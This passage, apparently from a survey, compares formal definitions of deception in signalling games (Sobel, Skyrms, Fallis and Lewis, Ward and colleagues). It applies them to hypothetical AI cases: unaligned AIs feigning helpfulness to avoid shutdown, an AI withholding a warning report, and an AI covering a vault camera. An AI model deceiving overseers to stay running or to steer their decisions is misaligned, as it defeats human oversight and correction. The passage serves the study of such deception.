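If false statements are impossible or would ruin the signaller, it can still stay silent. Kartik traces the study of this case to 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The classic result is that silence doesn't work either, because the target can infer what the signaller is hiding.

Suppose a seller has a test score for a product, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The seller can show the score to a buyer at no cost but can't forge it, and the buyer pays the expected score. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would pay 5.5, so sellers with scores of 6 or more would show them. The buyer would then expect a silent seller to have a score between 1 and 5, and would pay 3. Sellers with 4 and 5 would therefore show their scores, which would lower the price for silence to 2. Sellers with 3 would then do the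 same, followed by those with 2. Only a seller with a score of 1 has nothing to gain by showing it, so the buyer infers that a silent seller has a 1 and pays 1.

This "unravelling" requires that better news always brings the signaller better treatment. Consider a version of the shutdown game where AIs care only about staying on and aligned ones can prove their alignment without giving anything up. Whether unravelling occurs then depends on the prior. If 25% of AIs are aligned, the human shuts down any that stay silent, so aligned AIs prove their alignment and the human can infer that silent ones are unaligned. If 90% are aligned, the human may leave silent AIs running, in which case an aligned AI gains nothing by proving its alignment. All the AIs can then stay silent in equilibrium, and the unaligned ones stay on.

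Each signaller must also be able to prove what it knows, and must gain enough from doing so to make it worthwhile. A seller who has to pay to show the test result will keep quiet about a score that would raise the price by less than that cost.

The target must also know that the signaller has the information. Sobel notes that partial disclosure can be the only equilibrium when this isn't common knowledge. Suppose that half of all sellers have no test result and can't prove that they don't. In equilibrium, sellers with scores of 5 or more show them, while those with scores of 1 to 4 stay silent, like the sellers with no result. The buyer pays a silent seller about 4.64, the average value of the products sold by this mixed group. This is more than a seller with a score of 4 would get by showing it, but less than a seller with a score of 5 would. A seller with a score of 1 gets more than four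 times what the product is worth.

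## Definitions that refer to beliefs or intentions

The seller who hides a score of 1 says nothing false, and the buyer pays 4.64, which is the correct average value of what silent sellers offer. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, this seller still has an incentive to deceive, because a buyer who could see the score would pay 1. Other definitions depend on how the target's beliefs change or what the signaller intends, and under some of them the seller would not count as deceptive.

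### Lies and deception

Sobel hopes that clearer definitions will help agencies that regulate misleading commercial practices. He defines lying by what the signaller says, deception by how the target understands it, and damage by what the target loses.

Sobel defines lying in terms of the accepted meanings of messages. Let θ be the true state, which the signaller knows. A message that means "the state is in the set A" is true if θ is in A and a lie if θ is not. It is the whole truth if A contains only θ. A large bet in poker has no accepted meaning, so it is neither true nor a lie. The signaller's purpose doesn't matter under this definition, so most ironic remarks are lies. Many philosophers would also require an intention to deceive. Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false,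 and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but what the speaker thought mattered most.

A lie need not deceive anyone, because the target may expect it. Employers know that letters of recommendation exaggerate, and can allow for this. In a cheap-talk game, the signaller can even use a reversed code, swapping "high" and "low". Sobel uses this to show that any informative equilibrium of such a game has a version in which the signaller lies. Only a credulous target, who takes every message at face value, is sure to be misled by a lie. Conversely, a true statement can deceive a target who draws the wrong conclusion from it.

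For deception, Sobel compares the message with others that the signaller could have sent. Let μ(·|m) be the target's probabilities for the possible states after message m. Then m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n, after which the target would have thought θ possible, such that

μ(·|m) = p·μ(·|n) + (1 − p)·ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1,

where ρ is some set of probabilities that gives θ no chance at all. In other words, the beliefs that m produces are those that n would have produced, with some falsehood mixed in.

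Suppose a key is in the hall, but the target doesn't know whether it is in the hall, the kitchen or the car. Message n would lead the target to give these places probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and message m leads to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Sending m instead of n halves the probability of the hall and raises the other two. The equation holds with p = ½ and ρ = (0, 0.6, 0.4), so m is deceptive.

Sobel calls m strongly deceptive if some n would have moved the target from m's beliefs straight towards the truth:

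μ(·|n) = p·μ(·|m) + (1 − p)·I_θ,

where I_θ is certainty that the state is θ. In the example, n doesn't meet this condition, because it lowers the probability of the kitchen by a fifth and that of the car by a third. A message that led to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 would meet it, since these numbers are halfway between m's beliefs and certainty about the hall. With only two states, the two kinds of deception coincide. With more, strong deception is unusual because three sets of beliefs rarely lie on one line.

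Sobel considered using the target's initial beliefs as the baseline instead. He rejected this because a signaller could then count as deceptive even if the target drew the same wrong conclusion from every message, so the signaller might have no way to avoid deceiving. Under his own definition, the signaller always has a policy that isn't deceptive, and can't deceive a target who ignores the messages. But a message that improves the target's initial beliefs can still be deceptive if the signaller could have improved them more by disclosing more. The silent seller is therefore deceptive by Sobel's definition, because showing the score would have revealed the truth.

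The department head with a bias of 0.05 is not deceptive under the definition of deception as a failure to signal the truth. Suppose the right budget is 0.5, and the head reports that it is above 0.467, so the target chooses 0.733. An informed target would choose 0.5, and by Ward and colleagues' test the head has an incentive to deceive. But the other two reports that the target would believe, "below 0.133" and "between 0.133 and 0.467", would have made the target rule out 0.5. As long as the target reads any unused message as one of these three reports, the head could not have brought the target's beliefs closer to the truth.

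Sobel's definition can also count behaviour as deceptive when Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't, because it doesn't require any effect on what the target does. For example, withholding a warning from a human who would never launch a strike can be deceptive under Sobel's definition. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines are closer to Ward and colleagues' definition on this point, since they require a material effect on a consumer who acts reasonably. Sobel thinks his concept of damage, which depends on the target's decision, fits those guidelines better than his concept of deception.

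### Why deception survives in equilibrium

At equilibrium, the target knows the signaller's policy and draws correct conclusions from it. Some economists therefore hold that deception, defined as causing false beliefs, is impossible at equilibrium. Sobel disagrees, because a target whose beliefs are right on average can still be wrong in a particular case.

One of his examples comes from a model by Madarász. A signaller sees whether a state is high or low, then reports "high" or "low". Reporting "high" earns a bonus, but if the state is low and the target pays for an audit, the signaller also incurs a penalty. Suppose the bonus is 1 and the penalty 3. If the target audits a third of all "high" reports, a signaller in the low state expects to gain nothing whether it lies or tells the truth, so it may do either. Suppose it lies half the time, and that the two states are equally likely. A "high"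 report is then true with probability two thirds. The target knows this, but doesn't know which reports are false. When the state is low, the report "high" is strongly deceptive, because "low" would have revealed the truth.

The shutdown game works the same way when a quarter of AIs are aligned. An AI that helps is then equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, while one that refuses is certainly unaligned. An unaligned AI that helps is therefore strongly deceptive, but an aligned AI that helps is not, because refusing would have misled the human completely. Ward and colleagues' definition applies to the policy as a whole, whereas Sobel's can be used to tell which type of AI deceives.

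### Misleading signals that benefit the signaller

Some philosophers want a definition of deception that also covers the signals of fireflies and bacteria. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis, 2017) discusses the best-known attempt, from Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010). Skyrms replaces the target's beliefs with the probabilities of the states given the signal, which depend only on the prior and the signaller's policy, and he replaces intention with benefit to the signaller. Behaviour that benefits an animal tends to persist through natural selection or learning, so a misleading signal that benefits the signaller is not accidental.

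In Skyrms's account, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the signaller sends it systematically and it benefits the signaller but harms the target. Skyrms measures the benefit and harm by comparing what each side gets with what it would get if the target knew the state.

He illustrates this with a game with three equally likely states. The table gives the signaller's payoff first and the target's second. Fallis and Lewis suggest imagining a female animal that is terrestrial (state 1), amphibious (state 2) or aquatic (state 3), and a male who chooses whether to meet her on land (act 1), in the water (act 2) or on the beach (act 3).

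| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

At one equilibrium, the signaller sends one signal in states 1 and 2 and another in state 3. After the first signal, the target does best to choose act 3, which is worth 8 for certain, while acts 1 and 2 are each worth 5 on average. In state 1, the signaller then gets 10 instead of the 2 it would get if the target knew the state, and the target gets 8 instead of 10. The signal also raises the probability of state 2, which is not the actual state, from one third to one half. Skyrms therefore calls the signal deceptive and describes it as a half-truth.

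Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, replies that "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." He argues that the signaller has simply said less than it knows, since the shared signal amounts to "state 1 or state 2", which is true.

Fallis and Lewis compare the signal to turning over one of three cups, one of which hides a ball. If that cup is empty, the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from one third to one half. One of those two is also empty, so looking has made a false proposition more probable, but nobody would say it had misled them.

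A measure of accuracy supports this. Take the difference between each state's probability and its true value (1 for the true state and 0 for the others), square the differences and add them up. If state 1 is true, the total before the signal is

(1 − ⅓)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² ≈ 0.67,

and afterwards it is

(1 − ½)² + (½)² + 0² = 0.5.

Skyrms's test can count a signal as misleading even when it has made the target's view of the world more accurate. The test also has the odd result that a change in probabilities and its exact reversal can both be misleading. If state 1 is true, moving from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to (⅖, ⅖, ⅕) raises the probability of state 2, which is false, and moving back raises the probability of state 3, which is also false. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only when the target's probabilities, taken together, end up further from the truth.

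The shared signal is deceptive under Ward and colleagues' definition, as it is under Skyrms's. An informed target would ignore the signaller and choose act 1 or act 2 instead of act 3. The signaller therefore has an incentive to deceive, although it only gives a true answer that is vaguer than it could be.

### What counts as a benefit

Fallis and Lewis also think that Skyrms uses the wrong test of benefit. They describe a game with two states in which a misleading signal, sent in state 2, earns the signaller 4. The signaller would earn 0 if the target knew the state, so it benefits in Skyrms's sense. But it would earn 12 from a signal that conveyed no information. Under the policy they consider, the average payoff in state 2 is 4.5, so natural selection would make the misleading signal rarer, and sending it looks more like a mistake than a deception.

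Another of their games shows the opposite problem. Three types of signaller would all like the target to know their type, but they have only two signals, so two types have to share one. The target's response to the shared signal suits only one of them, and the other gets a payoff of 2. If that type sometimes sends the third type's signal instead, it gets 5. This is less than the 10 it would get from an informed target, so by Skyrms's test it does not benefit. Yet Fallis and Lewis count the misleading signal as deceptive, because it gives a higher payoff than the shared signal and becomes more common over time.

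They focus on whether something sustains the misleading signal. The signal might be part of an equilibrium, or selection might be making it more frequent. They admit that they have no complete test for this. They drop the requirement that the target be harmed, because harm to the target doesn't explain why the signaller sends the signal, and because people sometimes deceive others for their own good.

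Their main example of deception at equilibrium uses Skyrms's game again. The signaller now has a separate signal for each state but mixes up the first two. In state 1 it sends signal 1 seven times in nine and signal 2 otherwise, and in state 2 it does the reverse. Act 3 is still the target's best choice after either signal. When the signaller sends signal 1 in state 2, the probability of the true state falls from 3/9 to 2/9, and the squared error rises from 0.67 to 1.21. The signal is therefore misleading and is part of an equilibrium. But misleading the target gains the signaller nothing, because the vague signal would lead to the same acts and also give it 10 in every state. If being part of an equilibrium is enough for a signal to count as beneficial, a signaller can "benefit" from a misleading signal without being better off for having misled anyone.

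### Comparing a signal with its normal use

Godfrey-Smith instead distinguishes uses of a signal that help to maintain the practice of sending and heeding it from uses that would undermine the practice if they became more common. He calls the second kind deceptive. For example, a vervet monkey may give an alarm call when there is no predator, to keep a rival away. This works only because most alarm calls are genuine.

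Fallis and Lewis turn this into a test by asking whether the target would do better to respond differently if the signaller sent the signal more often in a given state. They then argue that the test misses some misleading signals and picks out some that aren't misleading. In the last example, signal 1 is misleading in state 2, but the target would go on choosing act 3 even if the signaller always sent signal 1 in that state. Signal 2 makes state 2 more likely when state 2 is true, so it isn't misleading, but the target would switch to act 2 if the signaller sent signal 2 in state 2 more than eight times in nine.

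Fallis and Lewis's version of the test may be too narrow, however. Godfrey-Smith's other example is a predatory firefly that imitates the mating signal of its prey. If every such predator already gives the signal, none can give it more often, but the prey would stop responding if the predators became more numerous. Similarly, suppose that 90% of AIs are aligned and that all AIs, aligned or not, help. No unaligned AI can help more than it already does, so its help isn't deceptive under their version. But if unaligned AIs came to outnumber aligned ones, the human would stop running helpful AIs, so the unaligned AIs' help is deceptive if "more common" includes changes in the population.

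In *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), Gregory McWhirter compares an individual with the other signallers. Suppose the target knows only what a signal means when an average member of the population sends it. According to Fallis and Lewis's summary, an individual misuses the signal if knowing that individual's own policy would lead the target to assign a higher probability to the true state and a lower probability to some false one. Misuse is deception if it benefits the individual. This definition covers a swindler who says "I love you" in a population where most people mean it.

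Fallis and Lewis object that no individual misuses a signal if the whole population misleads in the same way. They also give an example in which misuse informs the target. An average signal raises the target's probability for the true state from one third to two fifths. A rogue uses the signal more precisely than everyone else, so a target who knew this would raise the probability to one half. The rogue's signal meets both of McWhirter's conditions even though it brings the target closer to the truth. In Ward and colleagues' games, the human knows the AI's policy, so nothing at equilibrium would count as deception under McWhirter's definition.

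### Mimicry that everyone expects

The blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* simplifies the firefly case. A firefly approaches part of a forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. When a predator first imitates the flash, the firefly concludes there is no chance of a predator, and the signal is clearly misleading.

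Now suppose that the prey have adapted, and every mate and every predator flashes. After a flash, the probability of a mate is 2/3 and the probability of a predator is 1/3. When a predator flashes, it doubles the probability of the truth, which is that a predator is there. Fallis and Lewis accepted in 2017 that the predator's flash is no longer deceptive, though they agreed that it seems deceptive. They compared it to the empty cup, because it only rules out the possibility that nothing is there.

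Sobel's definition doesn't count the flash as deception if the predator's only alternative is to stay dark, because darkness would convince the prey that the area was empty, which is further from the truth. Ward and colleagues' definition gives a more natural answer because it depends on the prey's behaviour. If the prey approaches the flash and gets eaten, it has acted differently from how it would have acted if it had seen the predator, as the definition requires.

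A comment on the post describes a case where the choice of accuracy measure matters. An object is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses want to help the person looking for it, and the rest want to send them in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker knows these proportions, so the probability they assign to north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability of south rises to 2/3, and they walk directly away from the object. If accuracy depends only on the probability of the true state, as it does on the logarithmic measure that some philosophers favour, the witness has improved the seeker's beliefs. On the squared measure, the seeker's error rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis say that nothing in their paper depends on the choice between such measures, but the verdict on this witness depends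 on it. Sobel's definition doesn't involve choosing a measure, and it classes "south" as strongly deceptive because saying "north" would have reversed the two probabilities.

The post describes another way to deal with mimicry, suggested by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, which gives a signal the meaning it has in the part of the game where both sides want to communicate. Mates and approaching fireflies both gain when the flash brings them together, so the flash means "mate", and a predator's flash is false no matter how many fireflies expect it. In the shutdown game, an aligned AI and the human both want the AI to stay on. By the same reasoning, helping would mean "aligned", and an unaligned AI that helped would be signalling falsely.

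Fallis and Lewis (2021) changed their minds about mimicry in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, proposing a new account of what signals mean under which a mimic does mislead and deceive its target. Their account reintroduces something like Sobel's accepted meanings, even for animals without language.

### Can a fair arrangement be deceptive?

According to Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, it is a mistake to judge signals one at a time. He treats the signaller and the target as the ends of a communication channel that turns states of the world into acts. Each has its own view of which errors are worst, and together they have to find a channel that serves both.

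In Skyrms's three-state game, the vague signal gives the signaller 10 on average and the target 8.67. Another equilibrium, in which the signaller distinguishes state 1 from the other two, gives the signaller 4.67 and the target 10. Martínez considers a compromise halfway between them, which gives the signaller 7.33 and the target 9.33. Under this compromise, a signal that prompts act 3 occurs 70% of the time in state 1 and 30% of the time in state 2. When the signaller sends it in state 2, the probability of the true state falls from 0.33 to 0.3, and the squared error rises from 0.67 to 0.98. The signal is therefore misleading by both Skyrms's test and Fallis and Lewis's, even though the compromise treats both sides equally. Martínez adds that if the signaller manipulates the target at the first equilibrium, the target manipulates the signaller at the second, by never choosing act 3.

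However, the same compromise is possible without the misleading signal. Suppose the signals are "1", "2", "3" and "1 or 2". In states 1 and 2, the signaller tosses a coin to choose between the precise signal and the vague one. The average payoffs are again 7.33 and 9.33, and no signal makes the target's probabilities less accurate. Fallis and Lewis's test can therefore distinguish a fair scheme that misleads from one that doesn't. Martínez's objection is stronger against Skyrms, whose test would count the vague signal as deceptive in both schemes.

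A scheme can also be fair, or even good for everyone, and still mislead people. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* gives the example of a public health agency that advises people not to buy masks during a shortage, so that there are enough for doctors. If we consider only the channel from states to acts, the agency may have chosen the best signal. The post accepts much of Martínez's argument, but distinguishes describing the world to help people decide from describing it to control what they decide.

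### Intending a false belief

Most philosophers would say that the mask advice is deceptive only if the agency meant to create a false belief. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund express this traditional view in a form that a computer can check. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
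3. S does not believe φ.

Beliefs and intentions here are patterns of behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ was false. The test of intention, already applied to the shutdown game, is whether the signaller would switch policy if it were certain of the outcome.

They apply the definition to the signaller who is strong with probability 0.9 and always defends. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for doing what its type prefers, and a weak signaller prefers to retreat. The target attacks only signallers that retreat, so a weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. If it were certain to avoid an attack, it would retreat and get 3, so when it defends it intends to prevent the attack. The target doesn't attack a signaller that defends, just as if it had seen that the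 signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The target therefore believes that the signaller is strong. A weak signaller doesn't believe this, so it deceives the target.

This concept of belief can differ from the ordinary one when one kind of error is much worse than another. Suppose that 90% of AIs are aligned, but running an unaligned one gives the human a utility of −20 instead of −1. Running an AI that always helps then gives an average utility of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, while shutting it down gives −0.8. The human therefore shuts it down, just as they would if they had seen that it was unaligned. By the definition, the human believes that the AI is unaligned, even though they are 90% sure that it is aligned.

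The definition can also cover a signaller who doesn't know the truth. The AI that withholds the intelligence report at p = 0.3 does so to prevent a launch. If a launch were ruled out, it would have no preference between revealing and withholding the report. The human acts as though they had read that no attack was coming, which is false three times in ten. The AI doesn't believe there is no attack, because it would still withhold the report if it knew there was one. All three conditions therefore hold whenever the report contains a warning. They exclude SmartVault, where the AI doesn't intend the human's mistakes.

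### Degrees of deception

All these definitions classify a signal or policy as deceptive or not. One can instead measure how far the target's beliefs are from the truth, or how much the target loses by not knowing it. Here the first measure is the belief error, which is the average squared error of the target's probabilities. The second is the regret, which is the value to the target of seeing the fact, as in the discussion of truthful policies.

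Suppose again that 90% of AIs are aligned and that all of them help. The human's squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for an aligned AI and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 for an unaligned one, so the average is 0.18. The human gets 0.8 on average but would get 1 if informed, so the regret is 0.2. The table below gives the same quantities for other cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Belief error before the signal | Belief error after it | Regret |
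|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI helps, 90% aligned | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| A third of unaligned AIs help, 25% aligned | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SmartVault | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Withheld report, p = 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Reversed code, 50% aligned | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The error after the signal is partly due to the prior. Subtracting the error before the signal removes this part, but then the AI that always helps gets a score of zero. Averaging also hides misleading signals, because if the target knows the signaller's policy, a signal can never increase the average squared error, and no policy would look deceptive by this measure. When a quarter of AIs are aligned, the average error falls from 0.375 to 0.25 because some unaligned AIs reveal themselves by refusing to help. But for each unaligned AI that does help, the error rises from 0.125 to 0.5. A measure based on changes in belief therefore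 has to apply to individual cases.

Regret has the advantage that it excludes errors that make no difference to the target. A human who would never launch a strike has a regret of zero, whatever the AI withholds. But regret depends on the scale of the payoffs, so the 0.5 in SmartVault isn't comparable to the 0.6 for the withheld report. Regret can also stay the same when beliefs improve. For example, when a quarter of AIs are aligned, the human gets 0.5 on average, the same as they would get by shutting down every AI without looking.

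*Formalizing Deception*, a forum post, defines deceptive evidence by its effect on the target's decision. In its example, a police officer is questioning a murder suspect, and an imaginary observer knows whether the suspect is guilty and wants the officer to decide correctly. Evidence is deceptive if the observer would rather the officer had never seen it, whether or not the suspect told the truth. The post acknowledges that an innocent suspect who truthfully admits to being the last person to see the victim could therefore count as deceptive, while one who invents a convincing alibi would not.

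### Five cases compared

The definitions disagree most about the shutdown game in which 90% of AIs are aligned and all AIs, aligned or not, help. The human is 90% sure that an AI is aligned both before and after seeing it help, so the help is not misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive, because an informed human would shut down the unaligned AIs. The three-part definition gives the same result, but only for the unaligned 10%.

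Whether the AI's help is deceptive under Sobel's definition depends on what the human would have concluded if the AI had refused. If refusing would have made no difference to the human's beliefs, helping is not deceptive. But then the human would have left the AI running anyway, and unaligned AIs would have had no reason to help. The human has a good reason to shut down an AI that refuses only if they think it at least as likely to be unaligned as aligned. An unaligned AI could therefore have moved the human closer to the truth by refusing, so its help is deceptive. Plain Nash equilibrium does not settle this, because it allows empty threats.

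SmartVault raises the same difficulty for Sobel's definition because the AI never gives a plain answer, so the human's reaction to one is hypothetical. His basic model also assumes that the signaller knows the state, but the AI that withholds the report does not know it. In the table, "unaligned helpers" means that, under the definition, there is deception only when an unaligned AI helps. The reversed code is not an equilibrium, so its row assumes that the human knows the code and responds as well as possible.

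| Case | Ward and colleagues | Sobel | Fallis and Lewis (2017) | Three-part definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI helps, 90% aligned | Yes | Unaligned helpers, if refusing would have lowered the human's trust | No | Unaligned helpers |
| A third of unaligned AIs help, 25% aligned | Yes | Unaligned helpers | Unaligned helpers | Unaligned helpers that the human leaves running |
| SmartVault | Yes | Yes, if the human would have believed a true plain answer | No | No |
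| Withheld report, p = 0.3 | Yes | Yes, if the definition extends to facts the signaller doesn't know | No | Yes, when the report contains a warning |
| Reversed code, 50% aligned | No, the policy is truthful | No, but a lie if help has the accepted meaning "I am aligned" | No | No |

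## When deception is costly to the target

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a deceived target acts differently from an informed one but doesn't necessarily lose anything by it. In a separate theorem, they prove that the target does lose in games where the signaller affects the target's payoff only by influencing what the target does.

### An extra observation cannot hurt

The theorem depends on a lemma about the target's own decision. Fix the policies of all the other agents, and suppose that seeing V doesn't in itself please or distress the target, so that any policy the target could follow without seeing V earns the same in the informed game. Then the target's best payoff in the informed game is at least as high as its best payoff in the original one (Lemma 1):

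max U_T(π_T, π_−T) ≤ max U_T^V(π′_T, π_−T).

On the left, the target chooses among policies that can't depend on V, and on the right among policies that can.

Seeing V can't lower the target's best payoff, because the target can still ignore V and play its best response from the original game, which earns the same as before. Its best payoff rises if a policy that uses V does better.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes a more general result by David Blackwell about a single decision-maker facing chance. Adding noise to what the decision-maker sees ("garbling") never raises the best payoff they can get, but any other change to the observation can raise it in at least some decision problems.

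The lemma applies to any observation, including the signaller's behaviour. Given the AI's policy, a human who watches the AI and best responds never does worse on average than one who doesn't watch. Deception in the shutdown game can therefore leave a best-responding human worse off on average than the truth would, but not worse off than having no signal.

### Truth is best for the target

In a two-player game, suppose that for all decisions D_S and D_T,

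Pr(U_T | D_S, D_T) = Pr(U_T | D_T).

Ward and colleagues conclude that a best-responding target's payoff is then highest when the signaller's policy is truthful (Theorem 2).

1. Under a truthful policy, the target acts as it might have acted had it seen V. It therefore gets what an informed target would get against that policy.
2. Under any other policy, the target gets at most what an informed target would get against that policy, by Lemma 1.

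In the shutdown game, an informed human runs the aligned AIs, shuts down the unaligned ones and always gets a payoff of 1. The human also gets 1 if the AI's policy is truthful. The table compares this payoff with what the human gets at equilibrium.

| Share of AIs that are aligned | AIs that help | Human's average payoff | Loss compared with a truthful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | 0.8 | 0.2 |
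| 50% | All | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | All aligned AIs and a third of unaligned ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The loss is twice the share of the rarer type, so it is largest when the human knows least beforehand. In each row, the human gets the same result as they would by ignoring the AI's behaviour. That would mean running every AI at 90% and shutting every AI down at 25%.

Deception can leave the AI worse off as well as the human. When only a quarter of AIs are aligned, both would be better off if the AI could commit to a truthful policy.

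### What the theorem needs

The condition in Theorem 2 concerns conditional probabilities and, read literally, fails in the shutdown game. Suppose there are 100 AIs, of which 25 are aligned. At equilibrium, 50 refuse to help, and the human shuts them all down. The other 50 help, and the human shuts down 45 of them. Shutting down an AI is right for every one that refused but for only half of those that helped. The human's payoff therefore depends on whether the AI helped, even among AIs that the human shuts down.

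This happens because the AI's type affects both its behaviour and the human's payoff, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Ward and colleagues justify the condition by saying that every path in the diagram from the AI's decision to the human's payoff passes through the human's decision, but this is true only of paths that follow the arrows. The condition should therefore be causal, requiring that the human's payoff would stay the same if someone changed the AI's behaviour without changing its type or the human's decision.

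Without this condition, the target may be better off deceived. Suppose half of all AIs are aligned, and each AI that helps also does work worth 4 to the human, whether or not it stays on. If the AI follows its tastes, the human gets 1 for sorting the AIs correctly and an average of 2 for the work, for a total of 3. If every AI helps, the human gets 0 for sorting and 4 for the work. The value of the work doesn't affect which AIs the human wants to run, so the AI still has an incentive to deceive the human about its type, but the human prefers the deceptive AI.

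The causal condition isn't enough either. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, V and W, and the target guesses both. A correct guess is worth 1 for V and 3 for W. The signaller sees both coins but can send only one bit.

- If the signaller reports V, the target gets 1 for V and an average of 1.5 for W, for a total of 2.5.
- If the signaller reports W, the target gets 3 for W and an average of 0.5 for V, for a total of 3.5.

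Reporting V is a truthful policy about V, because the target acts as it would if it saw coin V itself. Reporting W isn't truthful about V, because the target still has to guess V. The signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's guesses, yet the target does better when the signaller reports W.

The proof fails because it compares each policy with a different informed target. A target who sees V gets 2.5 if the signaller reports V, but 4 if the signaller reports W. The two steps of the proof show that each policy gives the target at most the informed payoff for that policy, but not that the informed payoff is the same for both policies, which the conclusion requires. In Blackwell's terms, a report of W isn't a noisy version of V, so it can be worth more.

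This isn't deception under the definition. If the signaller wants the target to do well, it reports W, and this report would still matter to a target who could see V. The signaller therefore has no incentive to signal V. But Theorem 2 is about truthful policies in general, with or without a signalling incentive.

The informed payoff can also vary because the signaller controls V itself. Suppose a human has to guess whether a diamond is in a vault, and V is the picture from a camera whose lens the AI can cover. An AI that covers the lens and reports a black picture is truthful about V, but the human guesses correctly only half the time. If the AI left the lens alone and passed on the picture, the human would always be right.

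The theorem holds under three conditions.

1. The signaller's behaviour affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision.
2. The signaller's behaviour doesn't affect V.
3. Whatever policy the signaller follows, a target who knows V can learn nothing else from the signaller's behaviour that would help it decide.

An informed target can then ignore the signaller, so its best payoff, U*, is the same whatever the signaller's policy. A truthful policy gives the target U*, and any other policy gives it at most U* by Lemma 1. With two players, a policy is truthful exactly when seeing V would not raise the target's payoff, so deception always has a cost, because any policy that isn't truthful gives the target strictly less than U*.

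The shutdown game meets all three conditions. The game with two coins meets them if V stands for both coins together, in which case U* is 4. A signaller with one bit then has no truthful policy, but its possible reports can still be compared by the target's loss. The target falls short of U* by 1.5 if the signaller reports the first coin and by 0.5 if it reports the second.

### Damage from a single message

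The theorem concerns averages over a whole policy. Sobel instead asks whether a particular message hurts the target in a particular state, and calls this "damage". A message m is damaging in state θ if the signaller could have sent another message n such that

U_T(θ, y(m)) < U_T(θ, y(n)),

where y(m) is what the target does after m. The comparison uses the true state, which the target may not know, and keeps the target's way of responding fixed. It excludes harm that doesn't come from the choice of message. For example, someone who keeps money that they could have shared makes the other person worse off, but not by telling them anything.

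When 90% of AIs are aligned and all of them help, an unaligned AI's help harms the human. The human runs the AI and gets −1, but would have shut it down and got 1 if it had refused to help. The human therefore loses 2 points with one AI in ten, which accounts for the whole average loss of 0.2.

When only a quarter of the AIs are aligned, damage accounts for a tenth of the loss. The human runs one in ten of the unaligned AIs that help, which causes an average loss of 0.05. The other 0.45 comes from the human shutting down nine in ten of the aligned AIs that help, because it can't trust their help. An aligned AI's help isn't damaging, since the human shuts down every AI that refuses and the AI therefore couldn't have prevented the loss by behaving differently.

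### When a deceptive message must do damage

Sobel defines deception by its effect on beliefs and proves several results about when it damages the target. The first covers decisions in which each state has one right act, which gives some positive payoff, and every other act gives 0. If a message is deceptive in such a decision, the target would have done at least as well after some other message (Proposition 6).

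Suppose a key is in the hall, and the target can search only one place. Finding the key is worth 2 in the hall and 1 elsewhere. After message m, the target assigns probabilities of 0.2 to the hall, 0.5 to the kitchen and 0.3 to the car. After message n, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Given m, searching the kitchen has an expected value of 0.5 and searching the hall only 0.4, so the target searches the kitchen and finds nothing. Given n, the hall has an expected value of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.4, so the target searches the hall and finds the key.

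With other payoffs, the target might search the same place after either message. But if it searches the hall after m, it would also search the hall after n, because n makes the hall more probable relative to each of the other places. Conversely, if a message isn't deceptive, there are payoffs of this kind for which it isn't damaging.

With other kinds of decisions, a deceptive message can help the target by accident. Suppose someone offers the target a bet that pays 1 if the key is in the hall and 20 if it is in the car, but costs 12 if it is in the kitchen. After m, the bet is worth 0.2 − 6 + 6 = 0.2 on average, so the target accepts it and wins 1. After n, it is worth 0.4 − 4.8 + 4 = −0.4, so the target declines. The deceptive message leaves the target better off because the probability of the car is a third lower after n than after m, while the probability of the kitchen is only a fifth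 lower.

This can't happen if m is strongly deceptive, which means that some other message would have moved the target's beliefs straight towards the truth. If the two messages have no best response in common, m is damaging whatever the target's preferences, and only messages of this kind are damaging under all preferences (Proposition 7). Suppose the target's beliefs put weight p on the truth and 1 − p on some fixed mixture of states. It ranks each act by

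p × (payoff in the true state) + (1 − p) × (average payoff under the mixture).

As p rises, the first term gets more weight, so the target will switch only to an act with a higher payoff in the true state.

*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) extends this approach by pairing different definitions of deception with different kinds of decisions. For someone who decides only whether to accept an offer, beliefs are worse if they make the wrong answer look more likely to be right. The human in the shutdown game makes this kind of decision. For someone who decides how much to buy of a product whose quality is actually the lowest, an exaggeration is deceptive if the seller could have exaggerated less.

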